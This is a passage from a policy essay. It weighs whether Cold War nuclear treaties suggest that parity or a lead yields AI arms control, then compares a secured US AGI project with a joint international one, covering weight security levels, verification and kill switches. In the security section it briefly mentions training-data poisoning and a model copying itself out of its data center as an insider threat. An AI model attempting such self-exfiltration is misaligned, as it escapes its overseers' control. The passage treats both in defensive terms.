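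The Soviet order of steps would have left the United States exposed instead. It would have lost its bombs within three months, while its army was demobilizing and large Soviet forces remained in Europe. Nobody would have checked whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that other countries couldn't arm against the United States, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that Gromyko told a committee in July that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

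A trade of chips for inspections could easily start the same dispute, with Beijing unwilling to allow inspections first and Washington unwilling to give up its leverage.

The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) shows that American nuclear disarmament was still a distant prospect when Baruch's team met senior officers on August 22. General Ridgway understood the American position to be that the United States would give up its bombs only after every country had proved its good faith at every stage. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had never definitely promised to destroy its bombs and had offered only to dispose of them on terms the treaty would set.

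If the stages had begun early in 1947, they would have ended in 1952 at the earliest, more than two years after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Stalin could reasonably have expected to have his own bomb before the Americans gave up theirs. A follower has little reason to join a long sequence of steps if it can catch up before the leader has to make its concession.

The officers and diplomats at the August meeting also faced a problem that neither order solved. If some bombs remained, a country that cheated could strike with almost no warning. Eliminating them all would give other countries more time to notice a violation, but the first country to build a bomb in secret would then have the only one. Baruch had told the United Nations that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly. He used this estimate, an early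 version of the response window, to argue that punishment had to come too quickly to allow a veto.

By the autumn, neither government was negotiating seriously. Groves wanted to show the world that Russia had been given every chance, so that other countries and American scientists would support whatever the United States did next. In late October, Baruch was confident of winning a vote in the UN's Atomic Energy Commission by 10 to 2, according to another Department of State record. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. The Commission approved its report on December 31 with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made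 the result meaningless.

The Soviet position moved a little. In October, a scientific adviser warned Foreign Minister Molotov that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and that Stalin approved on November 9. But in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash program to build the bomb, so the change may have been an attempt to win the public argument. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

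In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously. It still complained that the Baruch Plan "postponed everything essential," according to a 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. After the first Soviet test, a speaker defending the Western plan told the General Assembly that American and Soviet weapons would lose their nuclear fuel at exactly the same moment, according to the United Nations record. The two sides still disagreed about who should own and run atomic plants, and no treaty followed. But symmetrical steps were much easier to describe once both countries had something to give up.

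### Why the monopoly gave so little leverage

The American monopoly was weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. It also had trouble assembling and delivering them, and its planners didn't know where the Soviet atomic sites were. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, but no American government tried this. A supporter of maximum pressure can therefore argue that the events of 1946 show only what a lead achieves without a threat of force.

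American officials were also too confident that the lead would last. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably continue until 1956, and Groves thought the Soviets lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. Bush and Conant's earlier estimate of four years was much more accurate than these more confident ones. Overconfidence made a compromise seem less urgent to Washington, as a safer lead does in the bargaining example.

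American scientists also had less time to examine the international plan because they spent much of 1946 fighting over who would control atomic energy at home under the Atomic Energy Act. The act's secrecy rules would soon restrict what they could share.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for so many reasons that better policymaking would not have saved them. They list some very different circumstances in which the talks might have succeeded. One is a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, which the monopoly thesis requires. Another is parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The failure of 1946 is good evidence that a monopoly doesn't produce agreement on its own, but not that parity would have, because Stalin might have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory.

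### The agreements that followed

The later agreements came under very different balances of force. The warhead totals below are rounded estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and include short-range weapons.

| Agreement | US and Soviet warheads | What it limited | How the parties checked | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 28,000 and 4,200 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors and aircraft | Monopoly thesis, on numbers alone |
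| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 30,000 and 9,400 | The spread of bombs beyond five countries | International inspectors in countries without bombs | Monopoly thesis, with five holders |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | 26,500 and 14,500 | Long-range missile launchers and missile defenses | Satellites and other remote means | Parity thesis |
| NATO decision, 1979 | 24,000 and 28,000 | Nothing yet; it paired new missiles with an offer of talks | No checks needed | Pressure by the side that was behind |
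| INF Treaty, 1987 | 23,500 and 38,000 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Exchanges of data; inspectors at bases and factories | Parity thesis, after pressure |
| START, 1991 | 19,000 and 29,000 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites, exchanges of data and 12 kinds of inspection | Parity thesis |

After 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to equal in the long-range forces that threatened each other's homelands. The Soviet Union had more warheads in total, but many of the extra ones were short-range weapons.

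### Two treaties under American superiority

The best evidence for the monopoly thesis is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Soviet Union signed it even though the United States had nearly seven times as many warheads, and 424 land-based intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 90 or so.

But the treaty did little to constrain either country. It allowed underground tests, and both countries conducted more tests after signing than before. Negotiators had first wanted to ban all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases. The United States had come down to seven visits a year, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors, so the two sides could limit testing without resolving their 1946 quarrel over inspection.

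An earlier pause under the same imbalance had ended badly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, though it didn't, and France began its own tests in 1960. In September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off more than 50 bombs in about two months, a series that must have required long preparation. American superiority had not deterred the weaker side from breaking the pause, but it did limit the damage, since the United States still had far more weapons when the series ended.

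In 1963 China was a poor country working on its first bomb. Its government denounced the test ban as a fraud that would preserve the great powers' nuclear monopoly, refused to sign it, and tested a bomb the next year. China thus rejected a limit that would have kept it behind. The China of 2026 is far richer and has different leaders, so this history is a reason to doubt that it would accept a limit on AI that kept it behind, but not enough to predict that it would refuse.

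The Non-Proliferation Treaty was openly unequal. It recognized five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967, and asked all others to give up nuclear weapons permanently. The others also had to accept inspectors, which the five did not. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations toward disarmament. Most of the world eventually joined, which is strong evidence that countries will sometimes accept a lasting disadvantage.

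By 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had almost 900 land-based intercontinental missiles to the American 1,054. The treaty let both countries keep their nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence that the Soviet Union accepted inferiority. The two governments had submitted identical drafts the year before because neither wanted West Germany, or many other countries, to have a bomb. The countries that gave up the option mostly had no bomb program or had a superpower's protection. China and France, which had small arsenals and wanted to keep them, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

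The treaty is therefore a better model for an AI agreement in which the United States and China restrain everyone else than for one in which the United States restrains China. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition of the first kind against superintelligence, although theirs would also bind its leaders.

### SALT I and the meaning of parity

The United States proposed limits on missile defenses in 1967, but Soviet leaders did not agree to talks until mid-1968, when their missile force was catching up. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks until November 1969. This timing fits the parity thesis well, because Moscow began to discuss limits on its main forces only when a freeze would no longer leave it far behind.

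The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, including some still under construction. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 1,618 land-based launchers and 950 sea-based missiles, and the United States up to 1,054 land-based launchers and 710 sea-based missiles. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut this to one site.

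The freeze's unequal ceilings are consistent with rough parity because they left out long-range bombers and warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. It had about three times as many of these bombers and more than twice as many warheads. The warhead lead came partly from missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, which the Soviet Union didn't deploy until the mid-1970s. Each government could therefore conclude that it was not behind overall.

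The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* that Nixon and Kissinger used the talks to compete with the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building large numbers of missiles, while the United States had stopped adding launchers and Congress was unwilling to pay for more. The agreement capped the number of launchers, where the Soviets were gaining, but did not limit accuracy or multiple warheads, where American technology was better. On this account, parity made a deal possible even though neither side was content with parity. Over the following years, both countries added thousands of warheads to their permitted launchers.

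An AI treaty that capped chips but not algorithms would encourage the same behavior. The government with better algorithms would favor the treaty more, which would make the other government suspicious of its motives.

Pressure also played a role. Nixon wanted an American missile defense partly to trade it away, and in August 1969 the plan survived a tied Senate vote on an amendment to stop it, with the vice president voting against the amendment. The Soviet Union already had a defense around Moscow but worried about what American technology could achieve. This is one of the clearer cases of a country using a technical advantage to get a limit. In return, the United States gave up most of its system, and the limit applied equally to both countries.

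Parity was not enough to keep arms control going. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement, it asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, therefore set equal ceilings. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and it never entered into force.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

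The Soviet Union began deploying a new mobile missile, the SS-20, in the late 1970s. It carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had no land-based missile in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983 and offered to negotiate limits on such missiles.

For years the offer seemed to have failed. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this type, and Soviet negotiators refused. They walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. Millions of Europeans had protested against the deployment, and relations between the superpowers were as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated 1,846 Soviet missiles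 and 846 American ones.

The 1987 INF Treaty is the best precedent for building pressure on a rival and then trading it for an agreement. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including a weapon it had spent a decade deploying, and accepted inspectors at its bases. It would have had much less reason to do so without the American missiles.

It is a poor precedent for McGuire's version of the idea for two reasons. NATO was behind in this class of weapon and deployed the missiles to close a gap, whereas McGuire wants to widen one. NATO also offered its new missiles as part of the bargain from the start and eventually destroyed all of them, while McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks.

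The delay is also a reason to doubt that pressure brings quick results. The treaty came eight years after the decision, and the Soviet Union had four leaders in that time. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms and was far more willing than his predecessors to let in foreign inspectors. Pressure may have helped him argue for a deal at home, but nobody can say whether an older and more suspicious leader would have signed.

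### START and equal limits

START was the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range nuclear forces, and it came when American and Soviet forces were almost equal. In September 1990, by the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads on 2,246 missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union had 10,271 on 2,500. The treaty limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

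START I, signed in July 1991, is the best case for the view that arms control came from rough parity. But the Soviet economy that paid for military parity was in sharp decline, and the country broke up less than five months after the signing. Gorbachev needed cuts more than Washington did, so the treaty also partly supports the view that arms control comes from leverage.

### Other things that changed

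The two theses are hard to test because much else changed along with the balance of forces. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. Within about a year, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared. By 1972, each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite without its permission, and the SALT agreements forbade either to interfere with the other's satellites.

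Satellites may explain the timing of SALT better than parity does. In 1946, Soviet leaders would have had to admit foreigners to prove that they were keeping an agreement, and they thought foreign access was dangerous in itself. Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off between transparency and security a main reason that arms control is rare. Satellites made the Soviet Union more visible whether it agreed or not. But they can't explain the inspections agreed in 1987, which had to cover small mobile missiles that are hard to count from space. Gorbachev's willingness to open Soviet bases seems to have mattered more there. By then the United States also had reservations about inspections. In the final months of the INF talks, it dropped a demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which would have opened its own sensitive sites.

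The best rival explanation for the test ban is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which McGuire uses as an example of fear making governments negotiate. Before the crisis, American superiority had lasted 17 years without producing a treaty that limited either country's nuclear program, and the balance of forces hardly changed between the crisis and the treaty. The crisis offers less support for McGuire's belief that a larger lead would create such fear, since the United States had a huge lead both before and after it. The crisis also frightened both governments, and Kennedy could not rely on superiority to save American cities if even a few Soviet missiles got through.

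Cost and domestic politics help explain the later treaties. Missile defenses were expensive and probably easy to overwhelm, so both governments lost little by limiting them. Public anxiety about radioactive fallout had built support for the test ban. The European protests made NATO's offer to negotiate as important to its members as the missiles. These pressures could produce an agreement under several balances of force.

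*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes from 1946 that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit them. That resistance explains much of Stalin's behavior and some of Washington's. But the Soviet Union let American inspectors live beside a missile factory after 1987, so the resistance can weaken when leaders change and the terms are mutual.

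### How far the cases carry over to AI

A smaller nuclear arsenal can still deter a larger one. In 1968 the US Defense Department published estimates of what various numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 72 percent |
| 400 | 30 percent | 76 percent |
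| 800 | 39 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,600 | 47 percent | 77 percent |

Going from 400 to 1,600 warheads raises the share of industry destroyed by only one percentage point. A country sure to have a few hundred warheads left after an attack has most of the deterrence it can get, even if its rival has ten times as many. This made unequal numbers tolerable in 1963 and unequal ceilings tolerable in 1972. It also gave both sides a reason to stop building, since more warheads would add little deterrence.

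Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a country's power. If no such point exists, a country six months behind may have no equivalent of a small nuclear deterrent. It would then have much more to fear from a treaty that kept it behind than the Soviet Union had in 1963. The leader would also have more reason to keep going. Both effects would make the treaties signed under American superiority a weaker precedent for AI than they seem.

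China has more than 600 nuclear warheads by recent estimates, and they limit what an American lead in AI could achieve unless the AI can neutralize them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or build a leakproof missile defense. It also cites Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. If Fearon is right, Beijing could accept second place in AI without risking its survival, and a deal on unequal terms becomes more plausible. If he is wrong, each month of American lead would threaten the nuclear deterrent that makes the lead tolerable to Beijing.

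Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Satellites can find large data centers, so negotiators have something to count, as they did with missile silos in 1972, but satellites can't show which model is running inside or how good it is. Two governments might be at parity without either believing it. The wide spread in published estimates of the American lead suggests that this is already a problem.

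Nuclear weapons also had little commercial value, so a government could give up a missile without losing export earnings, while AI is already a major industry in private hands. People had seen the destruction of Hiroshima before anyone drafted the Baruch Plan, but they still disagree about whether the worst dangers of AI are real. Zaidi and Dafoe count both differences among the ways the comparison fails.

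The slow pace of diplomacy also complicates both theses. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and START took nine. The nuclear balance changed slowly enough for negotiators to finish before their starting figures were out of date. A seven-month lead in AI could change hands several times during talks of that length. A planner who waited for the right balance before negotiating might find that it had changed before the first draft was ready.

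All this evidence comes from a handful of agreements, nearly all shaped by the same two governments. Each treaty built on the ones before it, so they aren't independent. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode of 1944 to 1951 as close to a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of parity from that of satellites, which arrived in the same decade.

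While the United States was far ahead, the Soviet Union agreed to limits on where it could test and on which other countries could have bombs. It accepted limits on its own long-range forces only once it had roughly caught up, and inspectors on its soil only 15 years after that. A verified slowdown of frontier AI would require China to accept limits on its own AI development and inspections at the same time. On this record, a large American lead is more likely to produce hotlines and narrow bans than the inspections a slowdown needs, unless the United States offers to give up part of its lead in return.

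## A secured national project or a joint international one

A government can give up part of a lead in AI only if the organization that produces the lead is set up to make that possible. A laboratory closed to outsiders would be hard to open to inspection later, even if a president wanted it inspected. Many planners who put a national lead first want such a laboratory anyway, inside a national project that one government runs or closely directs. The alternative is a joint project that several governments own. Either project would take years to build, and early choices of buildings, chips and staff would limit how it could be used later.

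### A Manhattan Project made of contracts

The best-known call for an American project is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. In the passage quoted in *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the Commission asked Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

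The details are much less dramatic than the name. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX" rating, which would make it a top priority for resources. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the project would have to run through such contracts and that the Commission had left the rest to the executive branch. Under this plan, companies would presumably keep owning the compute, and the government would be a very large customer with security demands.

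*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a version in which the government takes direct control. The Defense Production Act lets a president control the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. A president who used it to claim most of the country's AI chips would in effect ban frontier training outside the project without nationalizing any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

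Marsh thinks a national project could calm the race among American companies, but doubts that one run by the United States alone would solve alignment unless its leaders made that a priority. Such a project would also concentrate power, because leaders could claim that national security required keeping the best models to themselves.

### An Intelsat for AGI

People who want a joint project often model it on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues instead for Intelsat, the international organization that built and owned the global satellite communications system. Its reason is that people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce, and less for science or war.

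Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a joint project, though Forethought calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip supply chain depends on. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

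The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and new investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

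The two-thirds vote might restrain the United States very little in the first years. If unsold shares didn't count toward the total, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points assigned before any of the remaining 23 percent was sold. That is 67.5 percent of the vote, just enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone, so the only real check would be the need to persuade five other founders.

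| In the first two years | US national project | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute | Companies under contract, unless the government claims the chips | The project, with half the data centers in the US and half in other founding countries |
| Who works on it | Vetted company staff, and perhaps people with government clearances | Staff of the contracted companies, under vetting rules the founders would have to agree on |
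| What is locked down | Model weights, research methods and the sites themselves | The same, with the weights also locked against any single member |
| Who may inspect | A board, auditors and inspectors general, all American | Member governments, which would also submit their own large training runs to oversight |

A joint project need not be a restraint-first plan. Forethought tells American readers that its proposed project would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI." China could join as an ordinary member, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. China could also stay out and stop training frontier models, in return for cheap access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it did neither, it would lose all AI-related trade with members. Each of these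 options would leave China in second place, a position Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse, and the project would mainly restrain its own largest member.

### Five levels of security

Both kinds of project need to prevent theft, and planners on all sides now describe their level of protection using a scale from RAND (2024), a policy research organization. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The researchers focused on a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's restrictions.

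| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers trying easy targets | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access to weights; two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
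| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

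By 2026, whether a data center could reach level 5 security depended on what it was for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could construct level 5 sites for running finished models with proven technology, if the operators accept fixed software and few connections. Training is harder to protect because researchers keep changing the code. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the frontier labs, wants level 5 to be possible for those labs by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could put it in place within six months of deciding to. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March.

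In July, NIST (2026), the US federal standards agency, put the level 5 work on a workshop agenda, along with a RAND standard for level 3 and a data center framework from CAISI. According to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST has also released draft guidance on AI data centers, which the White House's AI Action Plan had called for. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

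### What the top level demands

Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. To defend against it, they would cut the whole research network off from the outside world. The computers in that network that hold the weights would sit in "weight enclaves," each inside a single building and running only code that staff had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other defense failed. The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets, with no windows, no wireless devices and shielding against stray radio signals.

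Staff would fall into five tiers by how close they came to the weights. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure zones without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Their employer would screen them again every 13 months. Everyone would fill in a disclosure packet modeled on the form for a government clearance, but a company can't check the answers the way a government can. The proposal therefore leaves open whether private vetting could be enough.

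The supply chain may take longest to fix. Level 5 needs AI chips that protect their own memory even when an attacker controls the host computer, and that can prove which software they are running. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection still depends on the host's processor. Chip designers have to add such features before a design is final, so a lab must ask for them years before it needs them. Buyers would also test samples of the chips and hold subcontractors to the same rules as suppliers. Training data is part of the supply chain too. An enemy could plant text in it that corrupts the model, and nobody can reliably detect this yet.

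Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that research methods are even harder to protect. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, and an employee can reveal such an improvement in a conversation. The top level of protection would split the research into compartments with separate suppliers and no shared staff, forbid remote work, restrict travel and possibly house researchers on site. These rules would slow the research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

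If the Task Force's dates are right, a project that started in early 2027 would spend most of its first two years below level 5. During that time, rivals could still watch it and steal from it.

### The case for hardening

The first argument for strong security is that a seven-month lead in models disappears the day a rival steals the best one. Gan also estimates that halving what China learns from American labs would lengthen its catch-up time more than slowing its chip growth would.

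Restraint also requires security against theft. Withholding a model that a company considers too dangerous to release achieves little if a foreign agency already has a copy. Two governments that agreed to stop developing their best models would each worry that a third party might steal one and continue developing it.

The same security measures would also help contain an AI, which both camps have reason to want. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the building as an insider threat, and they find that the defenses against it largely overlap with those against foreign spies. For example, a weight enclave limits outgoing data, which is very similar to the slow connections that Plan A requires.

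### How hardening hides progress

The main argument against hardening is Marsh's point that weak security provides a kind of transparency. With level 5 security, a country could go through an intelligence explosion without anyone outside noticing.

The timing makes this worse. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking mainly of a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect that at that stage, more of a model's value will come from research inside the lab and less from selling access to customers. Public releases would then reveal less about the frontier just as it began to move fastest, and a rival that couldn't see the lab's progress might assume the worst.

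Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much lost visibility would weaken deterrence. Suppose spies supplied exactly the 32 percent chance of detection that deters a breakout in Gan's main example, and better security then halved the rate at which they detected cheating. The chance would drop to 17 percent, and cheating would be worthwhile again unless inspectors made up the difference.

Hardening may also give the leader more reason to push ahead. If rivals would need seven months to match an AI model on their own, but thieves usually steal such models after two, the developer can expect a two-month lead. With good security it can expect all seven months, which justifies more investment and risk. But theft also keeps rivals close together, and in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, close rivals take less care. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either for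 AI.

On balance, the case for hardening seems stronger, provided that inspection comes with it. A government can tell a rival directly what its spies used to learn and let it check, but nobody can take back stolen weights. Hardening without inspection is probably the worst choice for anyone who hopes for an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would object to hardening with or without inspection, because their form of deterrence requires that a rival be able to sabotage data centers as well as see them.

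### Locks against partners

A joint project also has to guard against theft by its own host. The other founders' great fear would be that the United States waits until the project has built AGI and then takes over the data centers. Forethought proposes two defenses. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed.

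Splitting the weights makes theft harder, because a spy agency would have to steal from or recruit six governments. But any four founders could keep everyone else from using the model by withholding or losing their parts. Splitting also protects only stored copies, because a model has to be readable inside the chips while it runs. A host that seized a working data center might therefore not need its partners' permission to use it.

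The kill switches are meant for that case, but they create another weakness if each founder can act alone. Suppose each founder's switch has a 3 percent chance per year of going off because of a mistake, a hack or a quarrel. With nine founders, the chance that at least one goes off in a year is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24 percent. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce false alarms but make a shutdown somewhat slower.

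These defenses are also hard to combine with level 5. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data center with no outside connection can't have a remote shutdown device, so even a US president would have to pass a shutdown order to someone inside. Foreign founders would need their own trusted people on site, or a separate line that could carry only a stop signal. Forethought wants the data centers spread over several countries, while Thiergart and colleagues keep each enclave in one building and warn that their limits on data transfer might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. The project could still train in one country and run finished models in the others, but the country with the training site would then matter far more than the rest.

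Vetting would also be awkward. The five English-speaking founders have long-standing arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four would have to join those arrangements or accept that their citizens couldn't enter some of the rooms their governments partly owned.

### Keeping a national project convertible

A national project could leave room for a later agreement if its designers planned for one from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but wants any US project to be able to abandon the race.

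One recommendation is a verification team outside the core project, perhaps at Sandia, a national laboratory that already does research on remote sensing and verification. Tools for checking a treaty reveal little about the models, so the team's members wouldn't need the highest clearances, which would let them work with foreigners. American and Soviet scientists worked together in 1988 to test ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, while both countries kept their arsenals. The paper cites an estimate that engineers could build convincing prototypes of treaty-enforcing chip hardware in about 18 months, so a team that started when the project did might have prototypes within its first two years.

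The team could save a lot of time by sharing the project's order to the chipmaker. Level 5 requires chips that can remotely prove their identity and what software they are running. A treaty inspector would want much the same proof. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a defense contract with Nvidia for verification hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues want labs to approach chipmakers while designs can still change. If only the security staff make the request, only Americans may be able to read the proofs.

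Buildings offer a similar chance. The level 5 draft separates "red zones," which hold protected information, from "black zones" with no network path to it. A facility can contain both. A black zone would be a natural place for foreign inspectors to read power meters or chip counts, though the draft was not written with them in mind. One-way data links like those in RAND's design could carry reports out of the red zone while letting nothing in. Inspectors could enter a red zone only as vendors do, under escort and with a log of everything they did. Leaving a monitoring device behind would be much harder, since the supply chain rules would treat a Chinese-built device as a likely attack. The two governments would need to agree on who builds it long before anyone installs it.

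Hastings-Woodhouse would next have Congress limit the project by creating a civilian board of technical experts. Staff would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed before training, after training, before internal use and before wider access, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. A junior engineer could halt a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need senior approval.

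If the board published its thresholds, foreign governments would know what the project had promised not to do. They could check a cap on compute against satellite images and power meter readings, but checking a cap on capability would require access to the model. The project's security staff would dislike publication because it would also reveal how far the project expected to get.

The project also needs a stated condition for opening. Hastings-Woodhouse says that if the board accepts that a danger is real and sees no safe way forward for some time, the United States should tell China that it has stopped, ideally show proof of the capabilities that caused the alarm, and seek a treaty. But the board would have authority only over technical safety, while the president and the wider policy establishment would decide whether to talk. The project could therefore stop without opening, and level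 5 security might make it hard for Beijing to tell that it had stopped.

Congress could narrow that gap by writing the condition into the law that creates the board. The multiyear contracts the Commission proposed could also require companies to admit inspectors if the United States signed an agreement. A company hoping for a very large contract would probably accept such a clause, but would fight it hard if the government tried to add it five years later.

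The people who estimate China's progress should also work separately from those building the models, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet work had made them less careful. Builders who want to go faster have an incentive to conclude that China is close behind, and if that is always the estimate, the project will never meet its condition for opening.

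### What would make a leader open up

The government in the lead needs partners less than any other does, which is one reason the Baruch Plan would have had the United States give up its bombs last. The features above make it possible to turn a national project into a joint international one, but they don't make doing so attractive to the leading government.

Fear of its own models is the motive most likely to persuade a leading country to move to a joint project. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to show that very advanced systems are safe before it becomes possible to train them, so a board that followed its rules would probably have to halt the national project. The leader would then have some reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell China that it could catch up, and any proof offered might reveal research methods. But its lead would shrink while it waited.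 If China needs six to 12 months to draw level, the United States would have about that long to trade its lead for something. A leader is therefore most likely to move to a joint project soon after its own stops, and only if the tools for checking an agreement already work.

Allies could also press Washington to share control. Forethought imagines the chip-supplying countries threatening to withhold lithography machines, or to sell them to China, if it refused. Forethought acknowledges that these threats look far-fetched now, but governments that expected AGI to leave them powerless might act very differently. Allies' money could matter too, since the proposal projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would keep its majority, so it would give up little by agreeing.

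This makes a national project more likely to turn into a project among allies than into one that includes China on equal terms. An allied project could even make it harder to include China later. Changing the treaty would count as a major decision, so a president who wanted to bring China in as an equal would need the consent of five other governments as well as the Senate.

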